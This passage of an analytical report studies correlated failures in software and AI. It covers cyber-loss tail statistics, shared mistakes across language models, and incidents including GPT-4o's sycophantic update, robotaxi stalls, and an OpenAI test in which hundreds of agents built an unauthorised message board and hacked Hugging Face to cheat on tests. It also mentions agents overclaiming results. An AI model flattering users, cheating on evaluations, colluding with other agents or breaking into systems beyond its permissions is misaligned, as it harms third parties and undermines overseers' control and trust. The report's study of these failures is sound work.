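| Unauthorised contact or disclosure | 1,417 | $0.03 million | $3.6 million |
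| Malicious data breach | 719 | $0.53 million | $24.9 million |
| Configuration errors | 57 | $0.82 million | $18.8 million |
| Processing errors | 39 | $2.6 million | $86.4 million |

The median processing error cost about five times as much as the median malicious breach, so accidents may well be more expensive, but 39 losses are too few to rely on. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) used a slightly different selection from the same database. Its 33 processing errors had a median loss of $0.9 million and a mean of $49 million.

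### Databases of AI incidents

The main databases of AI incidents also draw mostly on news and trade media, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). Aviation's incident reporting inspired the best known of them, the AI Incident Database, but its editors have only public information, whereas air accident investigators can recover flight recorders. Another collection, AIAAIC, defines an incident partly as an event "that becomes public", as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) notes. Under that definition, an accident that a company conceals is not an incident, so it wouldn't be counted as missing from the collection.

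The databases differ greatly in size because their owners build them differently. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) gives 1,460 incidents for the AI Incident Database and 9,218 for the OECD's monitor, which uses language models to sort news stories. The OECD monitor also lists 5,312 hazards, events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Near misses ought to outnumber harmful events, but the monitor lists fewer hazards than incidents, so most near misses presumably never reach the news. The paper argues that because so much harm goes unreported, even a database that overcounts some incidents probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most kinds of harm. That may be true of the number of incidents, but it doesn't show how quickly incidents become rarer as severity increases.

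Fitting a tail requires a measured loss for each incident, but the AI databases generally give ratings instead. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates the severity of each incident, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats these ratings as ordinal. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so a tail exponent has no meaning for them. The tracker's contents also resemble those of the cyber databases. In one version, 567 of the 1,498 incidents involved malicious actors, and 314 were about the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems.

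*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) assigned numerical weights to self-driving vehicle incidents according to their severity. It classed 96% of the incidents between 2014 and 2025 as negligible or minor and only three as substantial, with a weight of 10 each. The weighted series seemed to rise over time, but the increase was not statistically significant, and the analysts had chosen the weights themselves.

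One fit to AI incidents uses real measurements, but of publicity rather than harm. *RiskNet* (2026) grouped 264,700 news reports into incidents, with an average of about five reports each, and found that the number of reports per incident roughly follows a power law with an exponent of 2.53. (If this is the exponent of the density curve, as it often is in such fits, the tail exponent a is one lower, or 1.53.) An embarrassing chatbot may get more coverage than a fatal accident, so this exponent can't be used in place of one based on harm.

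### How to fit a tail

Analysts usually fit a curve only to exceedances, the losses above a chosen threshold. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022) explain in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* that above a high enough threshold, losses from a wide range of distributions follow nearly the same family of curves, the generalised Pareto distribution. Analysts can therefore study large losses without knowing how small ones behave. If the tail is heavy, the far end of the curve is a power law.

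The most widely used estimate of the exponent is the Hill estimator. The analyst divides each loss x above the threshold u by the threshold, takes the natural logarithm and averages the results. If the losses follow a power law, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) shows that these logarithms have a mean of 1/a, so

1/a ≈ average of ln(x/u)

Suppose five losses exceed a threshold of $10 million: $12 million, $15 million, $25 million, $60 million and $400 million. Dividing each loss by the threshold and taking natural logarithms gives 0.18, 0.41, 0.92, 1.79 and 3.69. Their average is 1.40, so the estimate of a is 1/1.40, or 0.72. The largest loss contributes more than half of the sum of the logarithms. If a misplaced decimal point turned that loss into $4 billion, the estimate would fall to 0.54.

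Dacorogna and colleagues found such mistakes when they checked by hand the 1,100 largest losses in complaints to the French gendarmerie, which polices most of the country outside the big cities. They found few errors, but 90% of these were missing decimal points, which could turn €500.00 into €50,000.

An analyst who distrusts the largest loss can't simply delete it, because the other four losses in the example would give an exponent of 1.21 and make a tail with an infinite mean seem to have a finite one. The trimmed Hill estimator that Peters and colleagues used avoids this by giving extra weight to the largest remaining loss, which counts twice when one loss is removed. The estimate is then 0.79, whether the removed loss was $400 million or $4 billion.

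The threshold is harder to choose. If it is too high, few losses remain, and if it is too low, the fit includes ordinary losses that don't follow a power law. Suppose losses really follow a lognormal curve, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This distribution has a finite mean and no tail exponent at all. If the median is $100,000 and half of all losses fall between $19,000 and $540,000, the Hill estimator will on average give roughly these results:

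| Threshold | Estimated exponent | Apparent mean |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.74 | Infinite |
| $10 million | 1.02 | Finite, but only just |
| $100 million | 1.33 | Finite |

An exponent that keeps rising with the threshold is a sign that the losses don't follow a power law, or that the threshold is still too low.

### One event or many

The estimate also depends on what the analyst counts as one event. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes can be counted as two events, with 189 and 157 deaths, or as one with 346. Suppose a list has ten crashes, including these two, that each killed more than 100 people, and the Hill estimator gives an exponent of 2. If the analyst combines the two, the exponent falls to 1.75. Keeping them separate makes sense for studying how many people die in a crash, but the analyst has to combine them to find out how many people one fault can kill.

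The choice matters far more for the CrowdStrike outage, which can be counted as one event that cost the Fortune 500 $5.4 billion, as more than 120 company losses averaging $44 million, or as thousands of insurance claims. The single event is far out in the tail, but the separate company losses are mostly moderate in size. Malavasi and colleagues count losses by company and year, although their model does mark events that hit several companies. In such a dataset, a fault that stops a thousand companies becomes a thousand entries. An analyst who treats these entries as independent will miss the size of the event and believe the estimate is much more precise than it is.

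Reports about the same AI incident also need to be combined. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) cites a count of 5,499 reports for 1,366 incidents in the AI Incident Database. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) used three databases and had to merge OECD records that duplicated incidents in the other two. If duplicates remain, the most famous incidents, which are often the most serious, appear several times, and the tail of a fitted curve will probably look too heavy.

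### Exponents for cyber losses

Maillart and Sornette's exponent of 0.7 applies to thefts of more than about 70,000 identities. The largest theft, from the retail group TJX, exposed more than 90 million. Maillart and Sornette compared the power law with a more flexible curve, the stretched exponential, and found that the extra flexibility wasn't needed above the threshold. The power law did not fit smaller thefts. They attribute this to missing data, because criminals had broken into millions of home computers and the dataset contained almost none of the resulting small thefts. The fit is careful, but it describes the number of identities stolen rather than the money lost.

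The 2021 study of the Advisen data measured financial losses and found an even heavier tail. Malavasi and colleagues applied the Hill estimator to each business sector and each type of loss, and the typical exponent was below 0.5. They concluded that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, regardless of sector. But their estimates cover a range of thresholds, and the lower thresholds may have reduced the exponents, as in the lognormal example.

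The later study by Peters and colleagues gives more reason to doubt exponents this low, because the ones it reports don't describe the tail. For the 668 losses in the information sector, six methods gave exponents between 0.09 and 0.26. These appear to be fits to the whole sample, because the curves start at the smallest loss in the data, which was $1. With that starting point and an exponent of 0.09, one loss in ten, or about 67 of the 668, should exceed $129 billion, but the largest was $5 billion. Another method gave an exponent of 0.21, which depends only on the quartiles, so the exact sizes of the largest losses don't affect it.

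Peters and colleagues also tested how much the results depend on a few very large losses. Losses of $1 billion or more are suspect because they are often rounded, and companies may never pay in full what a court awards. They calculated what a company worth $1 billion would pay to insure against losses of up to $100 million, and how that premium changed when the largest losses in the data were trimmed. In finance and in administrative services, any trimming made the mean finite, and premiums fell by up to 86% and 93% respectively. In information, professional services and public administration, the tail stayed heavy, but premiums still fell by more than 99% in the most extreme cases.

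If the losses follow a power law, a properly trimmed estimate should stay about the same. The estimate moved a lot, which suggests that either the largest entries are wrong or the losses don't follow a power law. Trimming is a good way to detect these problems but a poor basis for forecasting extreme losses. Single companies do sometimes lose that much, as Boeing did when the 737 MAX cost it an estimated $18 billion or more.

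The French complaints have a milder tail. Between July 2015 and April 2019, 60,985 of them gave a loss, with a median of €522 and a maximum of about €8 million. For losses above about €10,000, Dacorogna and colleagues used their own method to estimate an exponent of 1.24, and concluded that the mean is finite and the risk insurable. Their narrow interval of 1.21 to 1.26 reflects only how the estimate changes when they leave out a random tenth of the data. Standard maximum likelihood gave 1.02, with an interval of about 0.97 to 1.08, which includes exponents that imply an infinite mean. The Hill estimator gave 1.04. At much higher thresholds, which fewer than one loss in 200 exceeds, other methods gave 1.47 and 1.61. The exponent also rises with the threshold in the lognormal example.

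Most of the complaints probably came from individuals, and the great majority of those above €500 were about fraud. Individuals can't lose more money than they have or can borrow, so a milder tail is to be expected and is weak evidence about companies' losses. The tail is still fairly heavy by insurers' standards. Dacorogna and colleagues give typical tail exponents of 1.2 to 2 for pandemics, windstorms and floods, and 0.9 to 1.1 for earthquakes.

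Henderson and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.74 for the number of organisations hit, which is the exponent most relevant to shared faults. To extrapolate to larger events, they assume that small and large events come from the same distribution and that events with more victims cost more. The second assumption is easy to accept, but their data include only four catastrophes, all between 2020 and 2024, too few to test the first properly.

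| Fit | What it measures | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Identities lost per theft, above 70,000 | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Malavasi and colleagues, 2021 | Dollars lost, by company | Typically below 0.5 |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | Euros lost per complaint, above about €10,000 | 1.02 to 1.24, depending on the method |
| Henderson and colleagues | Organisations hit per event | About 0.74 |

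All four datasets consist largely of breaches, frauds and attacks, so none of these exponents is an estimate for accidental faults. There is some evidence that the type of event makes little difference. Malavasi and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically between one model for all types of loss and a separate model for each. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2024) fitted models to five years of losses at a time and tested them on the following year. Using the actual type of event often improved the forecast of severity no more than assigning types at random.

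That is weak support for using attacks as a substitute for accidents, because so few of the losses are accidents that even a big difference would be hard to detect. The 2024 study reports that its tests may have low statistical power. There is also reason to expect a difference, since nobody chooses the victims of a bad update the way attackers choose theirs.

### What 50 large events can settle

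Even with perfect data and a true power law, the exponent is uncertain because large events are rare. The standard error of the Hill estimate is about a/√k, where a is the exponent and k is the number of losses above the threshold. With an exponent of 0.7 and 50 losses, the standard error is about 0.1, the same margin that Maillart and Sornette give. The 95% confidence interval then runs from about 0.51 to 0.89.

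This may look precise enough, but the forecast depends on 1/a. An event 100 times rarer is larger by a factor of 100^(1/a):

| Exponent | Size of an event 100 times rarer |
|---|---|
| 0.89 | About 170 times larger |
| 0.7 | About 720 times larger |
| 0.51 | About 9,000 times larger |

If one loss in ten exceeds $100 million, the amount exceeded by one loss in 1,000 is somewhere between $17 billion and $900 billion. The lower figure is about what Boeing lost on the 737 MAX, and the upper one is more than the yearly output of most countries. Narrowing the range to a factor of two would require about 1,400 losses above the threshold. At ten a year, those would take 140 years to collect, and software would change greatly in that time.

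The exponent is even less certain for accidental faults. If an analyst took the 20 largest of the 96 configuration and processing errors in Advisen's data and again found an exponent of 0.7, the interval would run from 0.39 to 1.01, which is too wide to show even whether the mean is infinite.

### The nuclear comparison

*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) fits a curve to the financial damage from accidents at nuclear plants, which mostly fail separately. Its dataset has 174 events. For those after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the exponent is about 0.55, an even heavier tail than the 0.7 in the earlier nuclear study. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 accounts for about 60% of the damage from all 174 events.

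If each fit had only 50 events above its threshold, the gap between this 0.55 and the 0.7 for stolen identities would be little more than one standard error and could easily be due to chance. In that case, the lower figure would not be enough to conclude that nuclear accidents have the heavier tail.

The two exponents also measure different things. If a breach with ten times as many records costs only five times as much, cost grows roughly as the number of records to the power 0.7, and an exponent of 0.7 for identities becomes 1.0 for dollars. The Advisen exponents already describe dollar losses, but only those of one company at a time, while the nuclear figures are meant to include an accident's damage to everyone. Combining the losses that different companies suffered from the same fault could change the software exponent a lot.

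The nuclear accidents also include some common-mode failure. At Fukushima, one tsunami knocked out the power supply and three reactors on the same site melted down, so the largest loss in the nuclear record came from a shared trigger. That trigger doesn't necessarily explain the low exponent, because correlation alone doesn't produce a power law. But it makes the nuclear record a less clean example of independent failure than it first appears.

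Even a fair comparison of exponents would not show which kind of accident is more dangerous, because the exponent does not measure how often accidents happen. Suppose one nuclear accident and 20 software failures a year each cost more than $20 million, and the exponent is 0.55 for nuclear losses and 0.7 for software losses. Nuclear accidents would have the heavier tail, but software losses above $1 billion would still be about 11 times as frequent as nuclear ones. Nuclear losses would be more frequent than software losses only above about $9 quadrillion, more than all the wealth in the world.

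## How often different AI models make the same mistake

An AI model's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust in training. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a flaw in one is in all of them. The copies may still fail at different times, because a language model normally chooses each word partly at random, so two copies can answer the same question differently. Copies serving different customers also receive different questions.

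The randomness helps less than one might hope. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed a class assignment in which 53 students put exam questions to OpenAI's models, 50 times per question. One of the exams, GPQA Diamond, has graduate-level science questions with four options. On 28% of these questions, whichever student was asking, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed on a wrong option. (Usually only two or three students tested a given question, but they wrote their own prompts.)

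If the errors of N copies of a model have a correlation of ρ, their answers count as only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. Correlation multiplies the variance of the fleet's losses by the denominator of that fraction. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) calculated that eight attempts count as 2.6 votes when ρ is 0.3, and found that giving each attempt a different strategy for solving maths problems didn't help. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) measured correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for repeated answers from one model. No number of answers can count as more than 1/ρ votes, which is 1.9 at the lower end of that range and barely more than one at the upper end.

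Differences in input can matter more. When Ding reordered the answer options in 48 of the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in every order for only 56% of them. So every copy can have a hidden fault that only a particular layout triggers.

A backup model from another company may make some of the same mistakes as the first model, even though its weights are different. AI companies train their models on overlapping data with similar methods, and the 1986 experiment with human programmers showed that working separately doesn't guarantee independent mistakes.

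### Measuring shared mistakes

Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so counting their agreements is a poor way to measure shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) instead counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. On a question with four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time.

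Models rarely choose all the wrong options equally often, though. If 80% of mistakes fall on one option and 10% on each of the other two, two independent models that are both wrong would choose the same option 0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1² = 66% of the time. Agreement of 60% on such questions would therefore not be evidence that their mistakes are linked.

This measure also ignores how often both models are wrong in the first place. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, include that in what they call correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA):

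CWA = cases where both give the same wrong answer / cases where at least one is wrong

If the models fail independently, with error rates p and q, its expected value is

expected CWA = h × pq / (p + q − pq)

where h is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question coincide. The corrected score is

κ = (CWA − expected CWA) / (1 − expected CWA)

which is 0 for independent models and 1 for models that always make the same mistakes.

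Suppose two models answer 1,000 four-option questions. Each gets 200 wrong. They both get 100 of the same questions wrong, and on 80 of those they choose the same option. At least one model is wrong on 300 questions, so CWA is 80/300, or 0.27. With h at 0.66, CWA would be 0.07 if the models' errors were independent, so κ is 0.21. Kim and colleagues' measure uses only the 100 questions both models get wrong, so it would be 80/100, or 0.8.

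Tieman and Markou estimate h from the mistakes of the other models in their study. This is a sensible way to account for tempting options, but if all models share a misconception, h rises and the correction removes much of that misconception's effect. A forecaster worried about a fault in every supplier's model would want to keep that effect in the estimate.

### Models from different companies

Kim and colleagues took most of their data from two public leaderboards that test language models on thousands of multiple-choice questions. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options. Ding's much smaller comparison tests GPT-4.1 against three versions of Anthropic's Claude on 46 of the science questions, using a chance level that accounts for each model's tendency to choose particular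 wrong options.

| Comparison | Same wrong answer when both are wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |
| Kim and colleagues, Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 of 15 | 31% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 14 | 38% |
| Ding, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | 6 of 12 | 27% |

The last result isn't statistically significant (p = 0.07). Ding's three comparisons also aren't independent confirmations, because GPT-4.1 is in all of them and all four models failed on six of the same questions. Ding calls the exercise exploratory, which seems right. The leaderboard results are much firmer. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more than random choice would predict, although that chance level assumes every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen.

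Models with a common origin shared more mistakes. On Hugging Face, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added only 2 points.

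A customer can't always tell which models are related. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

Tieman and Markou tried to predict shared mistakes from the way models write. They collected 50 responses from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, and measured how well two models' responses compress together. Texts that share patterns compress well together, so this measures similarity in structure rather than meaning. They then removed the similarity that comes only from using the same characters equally often.

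Pairs of models that wrote less alike made fewer mistakes in common on ten unrelated exams. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference in writing and shared mistakes was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. It was negative on all ten exams but clearly different from zero on only four. Average κ fell from 0.17 for the pairs that wrote most alike to 0.09 for those that wrote least alike, so even the most dissimilar pairs shared more mistakes than chance predicts. The correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation in ranks, and Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing dissimilar models makes a system more reliable, so the idea is promising but can't yet be used to certify a backup.

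*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation in errors between pairs of models was 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters, using different questions, typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. Some of the correlation between models is probably unavoidable, because forecasters who all give an event a 50% chance will have identical errors if it happens, even if they share no misconception.

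### Voting among models

If models made independent mistakes, asking several and taking the most popular answer would be an easy way to improve reliability. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models without internet access, using 305 four-option questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

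That figure may not be comparable with the percentages for pairs. If eight models fail and seven choose the same wrong option, 87.5% of them made the most common mistake, but only 21 of the 28 possible pairs (75%) agree. If only one model fails, the share making the most common mistake is automatically 100%, even though there is no pair to compare.

The 15-model majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help. That is a little harsh, because the vote beat 11 of the 15 models, whose average score was 74.6%, and a customer may not know beforehand which model is best. But if models with the same scores had made mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right at least 98% of the time. Shared mistakes therefore removed most of the benefit of using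 15 models.

Manrique and colleagues also point out that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Fifteen models guessing at random would do about as well, with at least one right answer on 98.7% of four-option questions, so the figure doesn't support their conclusion that the group "knows" the answer.

Results are similar for models that answer questions about images. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, found that 17 models from eight families were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the majority was wrong although the best model was right. Combining each family's answers into one before the final vote raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) argues for choosing models partly for their variety. In one example, a mixed group of models averaging 72% accuracy answers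 correctly, while a group of mostly GPT models averaging 81% agrees on a wrong answer.

Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. In an open-ended maths problem, the right answer can win with 40% of the votes if the other 60% are spread across many wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* makes this point, but it also finds that a model's mistakes often concentrate on one wrong answer.

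### What exam questions leave out

Faulty questions make models look more alike than they are. If the answer key is wrong, models that know the right answer will all appear to make the same mistake. Ding suspects that a minority of the science questions are ambiguous or have the wrong key, and mentions one where the key was B but all four models answered D. Two of the ten hardest questions about Colombian law depended on a document that the models hadn't received, and another had an option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

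Such faults distort results most for the best models. Suppose 2% of the answers in a key are wrong, and good models fail those questions. Those questions would account for one failure in 20 for a model that fails 40% of all questions, but two in five for a model that fails only 5%. This could explain part of Kim and colleagues' finding that accurate models make more similar mistakes. Another possible reason is that accurate models fail mostly on hard questions, which may have more tempting wrong options.

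A wrong answer in an exam is also very different from an accident. Every model in an exam gets the same question, so the results measure how similarly models respond to a common trigger, but not how often such a trigger reaches many systems at once. A measure that counts only identical mistakes would also miss some failures that matter. If two models recommend different wrong drugs for the same patient, the second model is no more use to the hospital as a backup than if both had recommended the same wrong drug.

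### Agents that act

Evidence about AI agents is much thinner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that agents with the same underlying model may fail together, but notes that evidence from deployed systems remains limited. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study of a three-agent triage system in which joint errors were 3.5 times as frequent as they would have been if the agents had erred independently. The agents agreed with one another in 57% of the errors, so checking only for disagreement would have missed those errors.

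The largest comparison so far seems to show little overlap between different agents' failures. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,244 failures from 22 agents, each a combination of a model and a harness (the program that gives the model tools and manages its work). It sorted the failures into 565 groups by cause, and only 27 groups contained failures from more than one agent. Nine pairs of agents were related, with either the same model in different harnesses or two versions of one model. Four of these pairs had at least one group in common, compared with 26 of 181 other pairs.

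But the agents didn't all face the same tasks, because the method generated new ones for each agent. Two agents could easily have the same weakness without both meeting a task that revealed it. The number of shared groups also depends on how finely the researchers divide the failures, and a stricter setting cut it from 27 to 13. With much broader categories, failures look nearly universal. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), eight models each attempted 100 long research tasks and overclaimed in 78% of the runs. Those runs shared a type of failure, but not the same mistake at the same step.

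Agents sometimes do better when they act differently from one another, for instance by not all selling the same asset at once. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports an experiment with coordination games in which language models were far better than people at making the same choice as one another, but far worse at making different choices when the game rewarded that.

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) tested seven models as trading agents in 64 situations. They removed the part of each response that corrected a gap between the price and the asset's true value. The remaining behaviour was more strongly correlated between more capable models, while having the same supplier made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than 21 separate observations would be, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs. The remaining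 behaviour also wasn't necessarily mistaken.

Ross and colleagues then put agents into a simulated market alongside traders who bought and sold at random. With good information, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of AI traders grew. In another test, every AI trader received eight false comments each round saying that the estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Each simulated market contained only one AI model, so the experiment can't show whether a mixture of models would have done better. A mixture might not have helped much, since every agent would have received the same false comments.

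## AI incidents in which many copies went wrong together

Outside exams and simulations, which give every model the same input on purpose, copies of AI systems have gone wrong together in the same ways as ordinary software. Some failed one at a time, some all at once and some in a cascade. Few cases are well documented, and most of those mix these patterns.

### A more flattering ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, a chatbot that about 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) cited widespread reports that it even supported delusions and destructive ideas.

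OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. OpenAI adjusts a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

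Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, much as in a staged rollout, and they seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. A larger trial would probably have missed the problem too, because people often give high ratings to answers that agree with them, so the sycophancy improved the measurements that were supposed to reveal problems.

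OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Unlike CrowdStrike's customers, users had nothing to repair, because the model ran on servers that OpenAI controlled.

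Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good postmortem, the report that engineers write after an outage. But ChatGPT kept working throughout, and the harm occurred in individual conversations. A flattering model posed little risk to someone asking for a recipe but might have posed a serious one to someone seeking approval for a dangerous plan. The Therac-25's faults also caused harm only after certain operator actions, but ChatGPT had vastly more users and its fault showed up much sooner.

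With so many users, even a short delay can matter. Suppose the update seriously harmed one in a million users each week, and all 500 million were using it. It would then have seriously harmed nearly 300 people in the four days between its full release and the end of the rollback. The rate is invented, and OpenAI's account doesn't include a real one.

### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. But the cars sometimes asked the company to confirm that it was safe to go. In a statement that Stanford CIS quotes, Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed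 some responses.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose Waymo can answer 100 requests a minute from its cars and normally gets 20. If a power cut raises that to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait five minutes. Any of these cars would have had a prompt answer if it had asked alone.

The power cut was a shared trigger, but the cars then affected one another through the queue and on the streets. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that this is hard to sort out if the operator treats each car as independent.

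More than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. The Voice of San Francisco reported almost 1,600 stoppages, so some cars may have been counted more than once. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve a car by hand. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that normal service had resumed by the next evening. Waymo later began sending the whole fleet an update to give the cars more information about power cuts.

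Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the citywide gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dark signals. That is plausible, but Waymo's cars clearly made the gridlock worse. At least three of them got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Stopping may be the safest response for a single car that can't proceed reliably, but each stop does more harm when hundreds of cars stop in the same streets, as they did here.

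A failure in Wuhan, China, involved fewer cars but stranded passengers. On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the road, which police blamed on a "system failure" (Reuters, 2026). Police began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. and sent officials to the scene along with Apollo Go staff (Caixin Global, 2026). Some cars stalled on elevated roads, and Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Wang (2026) mentions videos of rear-end collisions, but police said nobody was hurt.

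"System failure" could mean that the cars shared a fault or that they all lost a central service they needed. Tech Brew (2026) points to robotaxis' dependence on central cloud systems. If that was the cause, the cars failed for the same reason as the firms that relied on Amazon's Northern Virginia region, and fault-free driving software would not have helped.

China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles. The suspension also covered Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The official response to a shared fault can also harm companies whose systems don't have that fault.

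### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tests of how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find information that would help them cheat on the tests. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI.

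Did 700 agents join the attack because they shared a fault, or because the behaviour spread from one to another through messages?

There is good evidence that the attackers shared a fault. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model. According to OpenAI's technical report, quoted in CyberScoop, the company had trained this model for persistence and collaboration between agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that training had reinforced some complex forms of cheating, which may have contributed to the incident.

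The agents also had a common trigger, because many of their tasks were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of all the tasks but 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board.

Agents had built an earlier message board in May. OpenAI erased it in early July when it rebuilt the system the agents had misused, but within days agents found another way to leave messages. No surviving note had told them to do so. OpenAI's technical report says that the research model was in training while the earlier board existed. Training may therefore have turned a habit that first spread through messages into a disposition that every later copy had.

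The evidence that the attack spread from agent to agent is just as strong. Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. Then one agent posted a discovery that gave the others access to Hugging Face's data, and the share rose rapidly to more than 90%. Agents also gave one another assignments. OpenAI describes one agent that had decided it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

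The shared disposition and the messages probably both contributed. The disposition made the agents willing to cheat and cooperate, and the messages turned hundreds of separate attempts into an attack on one target. Some agents still refused to join after reading the board, calling the attack unethical.

Each part's contribution is harder to determine because Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board. They had no comparison group of agents with impossible tasks but no messages. Running the same model on the same tasks with no way to communicate could provide one, but the investigators couldn't run the research model themselves. METR wants future investigators to have this access, according to The Decoder.

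The answer matters for forecasting how many agents would join a similar incident. If each agent had attacked independently because of the shared fault, the number of attackers would have depended mainly on how many copies had impossible tasks. If agents joined because of messages they read, the number also depended on how many could read the same board, and a barrier between agents could keep a similar incident small. Messages can also reach models that don't have the original fault. About 5% of the attackers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, but this is weak evidence of spread between different models because the same company trained both models.

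OpenAI controlled the computers running the agents, so it could have stopped them at any time if the right people had understood what was happening. An internal team had seen activity on the earlier message board in late May. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious network activity to one of these tests and advised that it did not need to stop.

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. Many of the agents stopped running early the next day, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't establish why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack a day later. OpenAI says its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, which it hadn't used on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

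The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private collections of code, and obtained passwords and other credentials. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the attack failed, and that the potentially destructive cloud commands ran only as simulations. Anthropic and Meta have since said that their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

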